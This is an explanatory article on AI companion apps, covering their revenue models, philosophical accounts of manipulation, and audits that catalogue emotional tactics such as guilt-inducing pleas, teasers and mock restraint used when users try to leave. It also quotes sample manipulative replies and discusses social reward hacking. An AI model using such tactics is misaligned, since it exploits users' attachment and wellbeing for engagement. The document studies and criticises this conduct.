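# Emotional manipulation by AI companion products and the commodification of emotional engagement

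## What are AI companion products, and how do they make money?

An AI companion is a chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or confidant in a continuing relationship with the user. The user picks or invents a character, gives it a name and perhaps a face, and talks to it by text or voice for weeks or years. The software stores details from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones. *Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Measurement of Machine Companionship* (Banks and Li, 2025) counts Replika, which came out in 2017, as the first mainstream product of this kind. Hundreds of others have followed.

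Critics accuse AI companion products of manipulating people's feelings to keep them talking and paying. They also object that even an honest product turns an emotional relationship into something for sale. Both complaints are partly about business, so it helps to know what the companies sell and who pays for it.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of AI companionship. Banks and Li reviewed 71 scholarly works and found more than 50 variables used to measure companionship with machines. They define it as a coordinated connection between human and machine that unfolds over time, feels positive to the person, and is valued by the person for its own sake. This definition describes a relationship, whereas Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, define a product, one that uses generative AI to simulate ongoing, emotionally resonant interaction and so fill a role that people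 used to fill, such as friend, lover or source of therapeutic support. They find that chatbots across the market express empathy, have human-like traits such as names and backstories, and adapt to the individual user. The choice of definition matters most for ChatGPT, because a person can have the relationship that Banks and Li describe with it, although OpenAI built it as a general assistant.

### Kinds of product

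A companion app is a commercial product built mainly to provide AI companions. Some centre on one character. Replika, which allows only one per user, opens with a long survey about the user's wishes and mental health, then shows the companion as an animated figure in a room the user can furnish. Nomi also starts with a single companion, which the user describes in free text, and charges a subscription for more.

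On Character.AI, users write characters and publish them for others to talk to, and one person may chat with dozens. Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz are also character platforms. Many of their users want interactive fiction more than a friend, and Character.AI described itself in court filings as an AI entertainment platform.

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five popular apps and placed them on a continuum between the two designs. Paradot guides new users through creating a companion but also promotes characters made by other users. HiWaifu skips that step and offers a marketplace of mostly anime characters. Linky also has a marketplace, but it resembles a dating app because it fills the user's inbox with messages from strangers who may be human or software.

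Some people also use general chatbots for company. Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025) scanned 110 companion platforms and concluded that relationships with general-purpose tools still outnumber those with specialised ones. Muldoon and Parke leave general chatbots out of their analysis because the financial incentives behind them are so different. That seems fair for a company that earns much of its money from office workers and programmers, but less so for Elon Musk's xAI. Its chatbot, Grok, gained animated companion avatars on 14 July 2025, according to the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in Character.AI.

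### How many people use them

The usual growth figures, which Rauh and colleagues repeat, are 16 active apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. The last figure comes from the data firm Appfigures and covers apps that were earning revenue. Appetizer Mobile (2025), reposting a news report on the same data, adds that 128 of the 337 had appeared in 2025. That leaves 209 older apps, more than twice the 86 reported for 2024. Either many older apps began to earn money only in 2025, or the earlier figures cover something narrower, such as new releases in a given year. The number of apps has grown, but these figures are not a sound basis for calculating a growth rate.

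The top 10% of AI companion apps took 89% of the revenue, according to Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* (2025), and average revenue per download rose from $0.52 to $1.18 over a year. Consumers spent $82 million on companion apps in the first half of 2025. That is small for a worldwide app category, but it excludes advertising, which brings in more than consumer spending for some of these firms.

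Usage is harder to measure. Qian and colleagues put worldwide traffic at between 1.1 and 2.2 billion visits a month, with an average session of 3.5 minutes. The firmest numbers for 2026 cover only Character.AI. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) cites a sworn declaration by the company's chief executive that the service had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. An earlier, undated investor profile, Sacra's *Platforms vs Relationship-First Companion Apps*, gave 20 million users and 75 minutes. If the figures are comparable, which is doubtful, the company lost casual users and kept heavy ones. It also barred under-18s from open-ended chat starting in late 2025.

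Surveys find that many people have tried an AI companion. In a poll of 1,060 American teenagers cited by Rauh and colleagues, 72% had tried one and 52% were regular users. Quartz reports that almost 20% of US adults, and about a third of young men, told pollsters they had chatted with a bot meant to simulate a romantic partner. The teenage figure for regular use is more informative than the others, which include people who may have tried a companion only once.

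### Why people bond with software

People form these bonds even though they know they are talking to a program, partly because they anthropomorphize, or read human traits into things that lack them. Muldoon and Parke argue that this habit evolved because treating whatever behaved socially as a creature with beliefs and desires helped humans survive in groups, and that a chatbot that answers in a warm tone triggers the same reaction.

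Knowing that an AI companion is software does little to stop people from reacting to it emotionally. In 2008 the philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the word "alief" for an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes. Someone standing on a glass floor above a canyon may tremble despite believing the floor will hold. Similarly, a message reading "I missed you" can warm a person who knows that nobody missed them. Reminding them of this would not change the response, because it doesn't depend on what they believe.

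Alief accounts for a momentary feeling, but psychologists explain the lasting bond with attachment theory, which grew out of research on infants and their carers. *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises a 2026 working paper in which Julian De Freitas, a marketing professor at Harvard, applies the theory to chatbots. An attached person tries to stay close to the other, feels distress at separation, seeks comfort from them under stress, and draws enough security from them to get on with the rest of life. De Freitas finds evidence of all four in users of AI companions. In one study, 14 Replika users had worked the app into their lunch breaks and bedtimes. In another, Replika users rated the companion as closer to them than any human relationship except one with a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked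 it below their human relationships.

Fourteen people is a very small sample, and Replika's users chose an app for making a friend, so the ranking can't be generalized to the average person. De Freitas's explanation for the strength of the bond is still plausible. A film star or a treasured object doesn't respond to affection, whereas an AI companion replies immediately, at any hour, with hardly any risk of rejection. It can also appear to need care, so users come to feel responsible for it.

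### Where the money comes from

Every reply costs the company computing time, which makes a chatbot unlike most apps, where one more user costs almost nothing. Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays the news site 404 Media's reading of the chief executive's declaration. Its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. (The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as it announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).)

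The oldest way to cover that cost is a monthly subscription. Character.AI charges $9.99, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. In August 2025, Grok charged $30 a month for access to its companions, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology podcast. Few users pay. Character.AI took in $2.8 million from subscriptions in August 2026, which at the list price implies about 280,000 subscribers, or a little over 2% of its monthly users.

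Subscribers get features that the free version lacks or limits, such as voice calls, image generation, a second companion, or a better language model. Paying can also change how the companion behaves. Paradot, for instance, promises paying users one that is "smarter, more emotionally aware".

Companies also sell virtual coins that users spend on gifts, clothes for the avatar or extra generated pictures. All five apps in the study by Rauh and colleagues have such a currency. Coins make it harder to see what a purchase costs in real money, and they tend to leave a small balance that the user must come back to spend. Replika, Linky and Paradot also give users free coins for opening the app each day, which gives them another reason to return.

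Advertising has grown fastest at Character.AI, which introduced it in mid-2025. Its monthly advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to about $2.5 million in August 2026. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement every time a user opens a chat. Talkie earned three quarters of its revenue from advertisers in 2024, according to accounts that its Chinese owner, MiniMax, published when it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. Xingye, in the table below, is Talkie's counterpart in mainland China.

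| Product and period | Subscriptions | Advertising | In-app currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie/Xingye, 2024 (MiniMax) | $3.96m (20%) | $14.60m (75%) | $0.90m (5%) |
| Talkie/Xingye, January–September 2025 (MiniMax) | $6.60m (35%) | $11.19m (60%) | $0.96m (5%) |
| Character.AI, August 2026 (Rijo) | $2.8m (53%) | $2.5m (47%) | no separate figure |

Both firms charged users before they sold advertising. Talkie's 2023 revenue was less than $0.8 million, all of it from subscriptions and in-app currency. Within a year, Talkie was earning more from advertising than from subscriptions, and by August 2026 advertising brought in nearly as much as subscriptions at Character.AI. Neither firm has found the business very profitable. In the first nine months of 2025, after paying the direct costs of serving users, MiniMax had less than five cents left from each dollar of revenue from its consumer products,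 which include a video generator as well as Talkie.

Conversation data is the remaining source of revenue, and the least clear. Muldoon and Parke cite a Mozilla Foundation review of 11 romantic chatbots in which over 90% of the apps sold user data to third parties, and one collected information on sexual health and prescribed medication. But Talkie's revenue breakdown has no line for data sales, and the declaration from Character.AI lists only subscriptions and advertising as its main sources of revenue. Firms of this size probably profit from the data indirectly. They can use it to personalise the companion, which gives the user a reason to stay, and to help train the next model. HiWaifu's payment terms say that subscribers will help to improve its language models, but don't make clear what happens to everyone else's chats.

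### Why a longer relationship is worth more

These companies track four measures from the software business. Engagement is measured use of a product, such as time spent, messages sent or sessions opened. Retention is the share of users still using the product a given number of days after starting. Churn is users leaving for good, usually given as a monthly percentage. Lifetime value is the total profit a company expects from a customer before they leave.

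If churn is steady, the sum is simple:

lifetime value = monthly profit per subscriber ÷ monthly churn

Suppose a hypothetical app charges $10 a month and spends $4 a month on computing for each subscriber, leaving $6. Winning a new subscriber through advertisements costs it $40. If 20% of subscribers cancel each month, the average one stays for five months (1 ÷ 0.20) and brings in $30 after computing costs, so the app loses $10 on each new customer. If churn falls to 10%, the average stay doubles to ten months and lifetime value rises to $60, so the app gains $20 per customer without changing its price or running costs. Real subscribers tend to cancel fastest in the early weeks, so a constant rate is a simplification, but lower churn still raises lifetime value.

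Gyms and newspapers gain from loyal subscribers in the same way, and people often stay with a service because it is good. Companion apps are unusual because users stay largely out of attachment to a particular character. Rivals can copy the software cheaply. TBPN Digest points out that if a $30 subscription proved very profitable, a competitor could offer the same thing for $3. But a competitor cannot easily offer the same companion, with two years of shared jokes in its memory, so the user's attachment is also the company's main protection against a price war.

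Retention and engagement can be different goals, and which one a company cares about depends on who is paying. The hypothetical subscriber above costs $4 a month to serve. One who chats three times as much costs $12 and loses the company $2 a month. A firm that relies on flat subscriptions wants people to stay, and wants them to talk more only as far as that helps keep them subscribed. Advertising changes this because each extra hour gives the company more time to show ads. According to Rijo, two hours of use a day made Character.AI attractive to advertisers.

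Companion apps earn little for each hour of use. ARK Invest's *Is AI Companionship The Next Frontier In Digital Entertainment?* (2024) estimates that they earned about $0.03 per hour, nearly all of it from subscriptions. ARK expected this to reach $0.10 as companies added advertising and virtual goods, but it sells funds that invest in new technology and has an interest in making the sector look promising. Character.AI's figures for August 2026 allow a rough check. If all 12 million monthly users spent two hours a day on the app, they would total 744 million hours, and the month's $5.3 million in revenue would come to less than one cent per hour. If only a quarter of them used the app on a given day, for two hours each, the result would be just under three cents. That is close to ARK's estimate, even though advertising by then supplied almost half of the revenue.

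## When does influence on a user's feelings count as manipulation?

When a user says they are about to log off, an AI companion might reply with a farewell ("Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day."), a teaser ("Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing.") or a plea ("I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"). In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested all three replies in an experiment, taking the teaser and the plea from commercial apps.

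All three act on the user's feelings, so that alone can't make a reply manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs also act on feelings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses them as an example of influence that is not obviously manipulative. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and with coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative, but they disagree about what manipulation is.

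De Freitas and colleagues' working definition of an emotionally manipulative reply is one that invokes a specific emotion after the user has signalled a wish to leave, and attempts to override that wish by exploiting emotional vulnerability. This is practical for sorting transcripts, but readers can see only the emotion and the timing in the text. Whether the reply was an attempt to override the user's wish depends on facts outside it.

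### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. People have to notice an influence to weigh it, argue with it or resist it, and so to keep the decision their own. If friends parade martinis in front of someone who is trying not to drink, they are being unkind but not manipulative, because the person can see what they are doing. If they instead secretly fill the person's social media feed with articles about the calories in alcohol, they are being manipulative, even if the person makes a better choice as a result.

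The teaser fits this definition fairly well. People assume that someone who wants to say one more thing already has it in mind. A language model normally composes its next message only after the user replies, so there may be nothing more to hear when the teaser appears. If the teaser is there to stop people leaving, the user has also misunderstood its purpose.

The plea is harder to classify as manipulation, because anyone can see that it is an attempt to make the user stay. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Uber's app might ask drivers who tried to log off whether they were sure and tell them that demand was high. The philosophers concluded that this was pressure but not manipulation, because it was neither hidden nor closely targeted. They would worry if Uber timed the messages to when drivers' bills were due. A companion app could time its pleas in a similar way, because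 it stores what users have said about when they feel lonely.

The plea might also count as hidden because it doesn't show who benefits from it. In another of their examples, smokers see graphic warnings on cigarette packets and assume health officials want them to quit. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would be hidden even though the pictures were visible. The plea likewise shows a character who wants company and leaves out the business that profits from a longer chat. But this argument is weak for the many users who know the app is a business.

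Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the claim that manipulation must be hidden. In one of his counterexamples, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She cancels the trip out of guilt, and he has manipulated her openly. Susser and colleagues would answer that she either could not resist, which makes it coercion, or could have resisted and acted on a bad reason. That answer seems forced, because most people would call a guilt trip manipulative without first settling whether the victim could have resisted.

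Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim notices it. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would manipulate an inattentive buyer but not an alert one, though he did the same thing to both. Governments might then train users to be more alert instead of changing the product. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by separately defining "manipulative practices" as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A failed attempt can therefore count as a manipulative practice, but an open guilt trip still can't, because it isn't hidden.

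### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle's approach handles guilt trips better. In a 1996 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, he argued that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for those states. A belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. Guilt about leaving is appropriate when leaving hurts somebody. If closing an app hurts nobody, the guilt produced by the app's plea to stay is unwarranted, whether or not the user sees what is going on.

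Some manipulation involves no trickery, as when a child nags for a phone. Other philosophers therefore treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as a doctor letting a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. Noggle (2020) combines the two ideas in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*. He argues that manipulative pressure works only when people act against their own better judgement, so both trickery and pressure are attempts to get someone to make a mistake. A user makes this kind of mistake if they have decided to sleep but stay up to soothe a chatbot, even though they think doing so is silly.

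On this account, whether the teaser is manipulative depends on what comes next. The user's curiosity is justified if the companion has something worth hearing, but if it improvises filler, the user stayed because of a false expectation.

Noggle's 1996 version of the account is hard to apply to software because it defines the fault by the manipulator's own standards. Iago knows that Othello's suspicions are baseless, but a chatbot may have no view about whether the user's guilt is warranted. To cover chatbots, the account needs an objective standard, which other philosophers use.

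### Carelessness about reasons

By Klenk's own definition, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and does not care whether that method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. The test is whether the manipulator would have used the same method even if it revealed no reasons.

On Klenk's account, whether a reply is manipulative therefore depends on why the company chose it. A company that kept the teaser or the plea because tests showed longer sessions was careless in Klenk's sense. So was a company that chose the warm farewell only because polite goodbyes bring subscribers back the next day, and a company that depends on subscriptions has that motive. Klenk accepts these results. He grants that much ordinary selling is manipulative, and he denies that manipulation is wrong by definition.

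This is consistent, but a term that covers both the kindest and the most desperate reply won't help a regulator decide which to ban. The definition is more useful to an investigator deciding what evidence to look for, namely which versions of a reply the company tried and what it measured when it picked one.

### Four marks, and a definition without intent

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation might draw on, and a problem with each, without settling on one definition.

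- **Incentive:** the behaviour raises the system's reward in training. A system may never act on an incentive, and it may also behave manipulatively by accident.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how its action will affect some objective. This makes no claim about a mind, but researchers don't agree on how to measure it.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Nobody fully understands these systems, so it is unclear how much ignorance is too much.
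- **Harm:** the person would have been better off without the influence. Deciding what counts as better off involves contested values.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully assent to it, and coercion if people know about it but don't assent. By that definition, the plea coerces a user who sees through it and dislikes it. But that user can close the app, so "coercion" is the wrong word. Their scheme has no category for open pressure like this, which is neither persuasion nor coercion.

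An interface can be called a dark pattern without proof of its designer's intent. According to *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), the designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010 for interfaces that influence users' decisions to their disadvantage. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) notes that a dark pattern can work without being hidden. Rauh and colleagues base their audit of companion apps on a 2021 definition by Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer. Under that definition, an interface is a dark pattern if it changes how choices are set up, or distorts what users are told and when, in a way that serves the designer and leaves the user worse off, "regardless of designer intent". An auditor can apply this definition without access to company emails, but has to show that the user loses something, which may be difficult for a teaser that takes two minutes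 of a contented user's time.

| Account | Farewell | Teaser | Plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if its real purpose is to delay the user | Usually no |
| Trickery or pressure | No | Yes, if there is nothing worth hearing | Yes |
| Carelessness | Yes, if chosen only for retention | Yes, if chosen only for engagement | Yes, if chosen only for engagement |
| Four marks | Perhaps an incentive, if training rewards retention | Incentive and covertness, probably little harm | Incentive and more risk of harm, little covertness |
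| Dark pattern | No | Yes, if the user loses by staying | Yes, if the user loses by staying |

Ordinary opinion counts against the hidden-influence account here. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 American adults a user signing off from a fictional app and receiving one of six replies. People rated the teaser and the plea as more manipulative than a flat "Okay. That's all for now." Scoring higher than the flat reply is a weak test, but the plea hides so little that it should have scored about the same as the flat reply if people meant hidden influence by manipulation. The study also gives some support to the worry behind the hidden-influence account. The plea made people more inclined to quit the app and to criticise it to others, while the teaser did neither, so users may be least likely to punish subtle tactics.

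Noggle's account of manipulation as an induced mistake seems the best one for companion apps, provided the standard for a mistake is objective. It distinguishes the farewell from the plea and explains why the teaser is a borderline case. The dark-pattern definition is easier to use in an audit, though.

### Can a product manipulate if nobody intended it?

Susser and colleagues argue that influence is manipulation only if someone intends it to be hidden, because manipulation implies a manipulator. But a company can let software try many versions of a reply and keep whichever holds users longest, and the software may end up using guilt trips that no employee wrote or read. A language model may also copy clingy goodbyes from the novels it was trained on.

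It seems too generous to the company to insist that manipulation requires intent and that such software therefore only does something resembling it. The philosopher Marcia Baron, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, argues that a manipulator needs only to aim to get people to do what she wants and to be reckless about how she does it. A company that rewards its chatbot for longer conversations has that aim, and it is reckless if it never checks what the chatbot tells people who are trying to leave.

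A chatbot may produce clingy goodbyes because its model learned them from novels. If the company had no reason to expect them and did not select for them, it has released a faulty product but has not manipulated anyone. It becomes manipulation if the company finds out and keeps the goodbyes because they bring in money.

We may be able to distinguish copying from something more like planning. Carroll and colleagues suggest looking at whether a system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence. Suppose engineers retrain a companion in a setting where pleading no longer prolongs conversations. If it switches to another tactic that does, this is evidence of intent in their sense, but if it keeps pleading, it was probably just copying.

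*Why Human–AI Relationships Need Socioaffective Alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure called social reward hacking. In AI research, reward hacking means scoring well on the training measure without doing what the designers wanted. In the social version, a system uses social and emotional cues to shape the user's preferences and perceptions in a way that brings short-term rewards, such as longer conversations, more personal disclosures or higher ratings, but harms the user's long-term psychological wellbeing. A plea that keeps the user talking for ten more minutes at bedtime would qualify if it became a habit and left the user worse off. Social reward hacking doesn't have to be intended or hidden.

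They also argue that a long relationship with a companion changes what the user wants, while developers usually treat the user's preferences as fixed and judge the system by whether it satisfies them. A companion that has made someone dependent may get excellent ratings from that person, so the ratings can't show whether the dependence was good for the user. In their argument, "socioaffective alignment" is the goal of making AI behave well within a relationship that is itself changing the user.

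### Does the user consent?

Companies can reply that users know what they are getting. Replika users know it is software, and many people on Character.AI are writing fiction. Theatre audiences pay to have their emotions played on, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions drama as a case in which playing on emotions does not seem wrong.

Knowing that the companion is software is a weak form of consent, because a person can understand a technique without agreeing to it. A person can also react to a message while disbelieving it, as Gendler's idea of alief suggests. Klenk gives the example of a marketing expert who knows exactly why she starts seeing advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She does her best to ignore them but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

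A better defence is that the user chose the role-play. Someone who asks for a jealous vampire has agreed to some jealousy. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that courtship often involves manipulation, and that much of it is harmless or valuable. If so, a convincing fictional romance might need some manipulation too. But consent to a story covers only what happens inside it. A theatre audience that agrees to be moved to tears hasn't agreed to let the actors block the exits. When a user says "I'm going to head off now", they are normally speaking as themselves rather than in character, and a plea to stay puts pressure on what they do outside the story.

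It is sometimes unclear whether a goodbye is part of the scene or means the user wants to leave. An app could ask once, out of character, whether the user wants to stop, or provide an exit that the character can't comment on. Without a safeguard like these, consent to pressure is hard to withdraw, because trying to withdraw it sets off more pressure.

Carroll and colleagues discuss asking people in advance as another way to find out what they agree to. In their example, Facebook asks users how much time they would want to spend there next month. A companion app could ask the same question, and also whether users want it to try to keep them talking. A user who says yes to the second question has given far better consent than one who only knows that the companion is a program. Asking again later would also help, although by then the companion may have changed the user's answer.

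### Is simulated affection deceptive in itself?

Even the warm farewell may be deceptive, because it includes the words "I hope" and, on the usual view, the software has no hopes. If so, the problem with companion apps goes well beyond what they say when people leave.

Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow made this kind of argument about robots for the elderly in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006). They argued that robots can't provide real care or friendship, so a person who feels loved by one is mistaken about something important. People want others to care about them, and merely feeling cared for is a poor substitute. To the extent that the comfort a robot gives depends on this mistake, providing it means deceiving the person, even if the result is pleasant.

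John Danaher takes a more permissive view in *Robot Betrayal* (2020). He distinguishes superficial state deception, in which a robot signals an inner state it lacks, from hidden state deception, in which it conceals a capacity or purpose it has. He doesn't think the superficial kind is really deception. People can only judge one another's feelings by behaviour, so he argues that consistently affectionate behaviour is enough from a robot too. He considers hidden state deception much more serious and thinks it can amount to betrayal. An example would be a robot that turns its head away to suggest it has stopped watching but keeps recording.

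The Sparrows' argument is strongest for people who don't understand what they are talking to, such as a small child or someone with dementia. It is weaker for an adult who knows the companion is software and enjoys the warmth anyway, because that person holds no false belief. Danaher's argument relies heavily on behaviour, but on his account a companion's "take care" can be harmless.

The permissive view gives the plea much less protection. Behaviour is evidence of need only if it goes beyond words, and a companion that says "I need you" typically does nothing while the user is away to support the claim. "I exist solely for you" also misdescribes the product's purpose, which is partly to make money for a company. That comes close to the hidden purpose Danaher himself condemns. So the plea looks deceptive even on the permissive view, at least when the user believes it.

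## Which emotional tactics have been found in companion apps?

We can't tell from two examples, the teaser and the plea, whether such replies are routine or rare in commercial apps. An outsider can find out by saying goodbye to an app a few hundred times and reading the replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did. Other researchers have examined the apps screen by screen, or collected the complaints and screenshots that users post online.

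### How often users say goodbye

Apps can use farewell tactics only when users say goodbye, so De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether users do this rather than just closing the app. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 parting expressions, including abbreviations like "gtg" and common misspellings.

The first set of conversations came from Cleverbot, a chatbot online since 2008. Of 2,650 conversations from two days in 2021 and 2022, 23.2% contained a goodbye. So did 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a companion app for wellbeing, and 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment, in which 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day.

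Most conversations had no goodbye. Longer ones were more likely to include one, and more than half of the longest did. The researchers take this as a sign that engaged users treat the chatbot more like a person. That may be right, but a longer conversation also has more chances to include one of the listed goodbye phrases. None of the data came from Replika, Character.AI or the other mass-market apps that the team later audited, and users of those apps may behave differently.

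### An audit of 1,200 farewells

The audit covered PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. In each conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4o posed as the user. It opened with a question or a casual remark and chatted until each side had sent four messages. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's next reply. They did this 200 times per app, each time with a new account or a fresh conversation so that the app had no history with the user. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they picked popular characters at random.

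The replies were real, but no human was trying to leave in any of these 1,200 exchanges, which De Freitas and colleagues call "real farewells", so the audit can't show whether anyone would have stayed. The team tested that separately, in experiments with people.

Two of the researchers read the replies, drew up six categories of manipulation, and sorted every reply into them. Their agreement was 0.91 or higher for every app, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. This means the categories are easy to apply, but it doesn't establish that each one is manipulation, since both readers used a scheme they had agreed on beforehand.

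The table lists the six tactics. The last column is calculated from the published percentages and covers the 1,000 farewells sent to the five apps other than Flourish. Some replies used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Example | Share of farewells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 12.8% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 7.9% |
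| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 7.4% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | "I took a selfie today...Do you want to see it?" | 5.8% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Acts as if the user needs permission to go | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 5.0% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | A companion might go on describing its favourite film | 1.2% |

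The most common tactic is also the mildest. It consists of replies like "You're leaving already?", which a host may say to a departing guest and few people would call manipulation. These replies could reasonably be excluded. They make up 128 of the 374 manipulative replies, and the remaining 246 still amount to about a quarter of all farewells to the five apps.

The example of restraint above is a role-play stage direction, printed between asterisks as is common online. Some popular characters are presumably jealous or possessive because their authors wanted them to be, and a random draw from popular characters would include some of these. The audit's results for PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI may therefore partly reflect the tastes of the people who write and choose characters. That can't explain the results for Replika, which has no marketplace of other people's characters and still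 replied manipulatively to almost a third of goodbyes.

### Differences between apps

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Rate | Carried advertising | Sold paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | No | No |

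De Freitas and colleagues' headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. Their discussion at one point says "nearly half", which is too high for either average. With 200 replies per app, the margin of error is up to seven percentage points either way, so PolyBuzz and Talkie are effectively tied, as are Replika and Character.AI. The gaps between those two pairs and between Character.AI and Chai are too large to be chance.

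The researchers included Flourish as a contrast because it is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit, and had nothing to sell inside the app. They expected it not to manipulate users who said goodbye, and they found no manipulation in 200 goodbyes. That result is consistent with a true rate of about 1%, but not with rates close to those of the other apps.

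Flourish is good evidence that a companion built on a language model can let users leave. It is weaker evidence that the profit motive explains the other five apps' behavior, because Flourish also differs from them in purpose, audience and probably its instructions to the model. The rates among those five don't consistently follow business model either. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried advertising, which rewards longer chats, and had the highest rates. But Chai also carried advertising and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika had no advertising and the third-highest rate. Six apps are too few to separate the possible causes.

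The tactics appeared after only four exchanges with a stranger, so they seem to be how these apps behave by default. The audit didn't test how a companion responds to someone it has talked to every night for a year, which could be gentler or worse. The figures are also getting old, because the audit took place before 24 May 2025, when the team reused replies from it in an experiment, and companies have had time to change their models since.

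### How the relationship helps to sell

In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues looked at most of the other moments in the use of a companion app besides farewells. They went through Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi from the first screen to cancelling the subscription. They chose these five from a list of more than 130 apps because they had the most users among those that let people customise a companion and focus on simulating a relationship. Only Replika was also in the farewell audit.

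One researcher posed as a new user on a factory-reset phone, followed a script and recorded the screen. In the first round, the researcher opened an account and made a character. In the second, they tried everything available without paying, including the settings and shops. In the third, they bought some in-app currency and then a subscription, used the paid features, and cancelled. They also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it would send.

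For the second and third rounds, two researchers separately reviewed each recording using a questionnaire. They checked, for example, whether a screen left out information the user needed, whether one button was much more prominent than another, and whether the companion claimed to be hungry or sad. They then compared and merged their notes.

| What the researchers noted | HiWaifu | Linky | Nomi | Paradot | Replika | Total |
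|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing, unclear or misleading information | 14 | 14 | 15 | 18 | 26 | 87 |
| Skewed or restricted choices | 21 | 20 | 22 | 13 | 24 | 100 |
| Other dark patterns | 18 | 25 | 13 | 20 | 13 | 89 |
| Anthropomorphic design | 19 | 18 | 25 | 58 | 51 | 171 |
| Stereotypes and erotica | 3 | 33 | 4 | 13 | 2 | 55 |

Another 65 notes recorded crashes and poor-quality output. Rauh and colleagues give a total of 575 annotations, although their published categories add up to 567. The numbers are a rough guide because an app with more screens offers more to annotate, and a tiny "X" beside a huge "subscribe" button counts the same as a companion that begs. The two annotators disagreed about 12% of the "other dark patterns", twice the average rate for the study. For example, they couldn't agree on whether it is a dark pattern for a character to thank the user for a purchase.

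Many of the dark patterns in companion apps, such as buttons that favor one choice and vague subscription terms, are also common in online shopping. Unlike other online sellers, companion apps can also use the companion itself to make the sale.

Replika's animated companion stands in the background of the subscription screen and reacts happily when the user buys something for it. In Paradot, an annotator learned that the companion was forming memories of their conversations, but when they tapped to read them, the app asked them to upgrade. Locking features is ordinary marketing, but here the locked feature is the companion's record of the user, and the app mentions it before asking for money.

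Linky, Paradot and Replika also give the relationship a level, like those in video games. Users raise it by taking certain actions, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". Paradot keeps score in "relationship points". This gives users who want to feel closer to the companion specific things to do in the app.

Other tactics involve the time users spend away from the app. Replika's companion keeps a diary of what it "did" and "thought" while the user was away, and some of the entries seem to prompt the user to share something personal in return. Companions in some apps express worry after an absence. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and users had to find at least four settings on two screens to turn them off.

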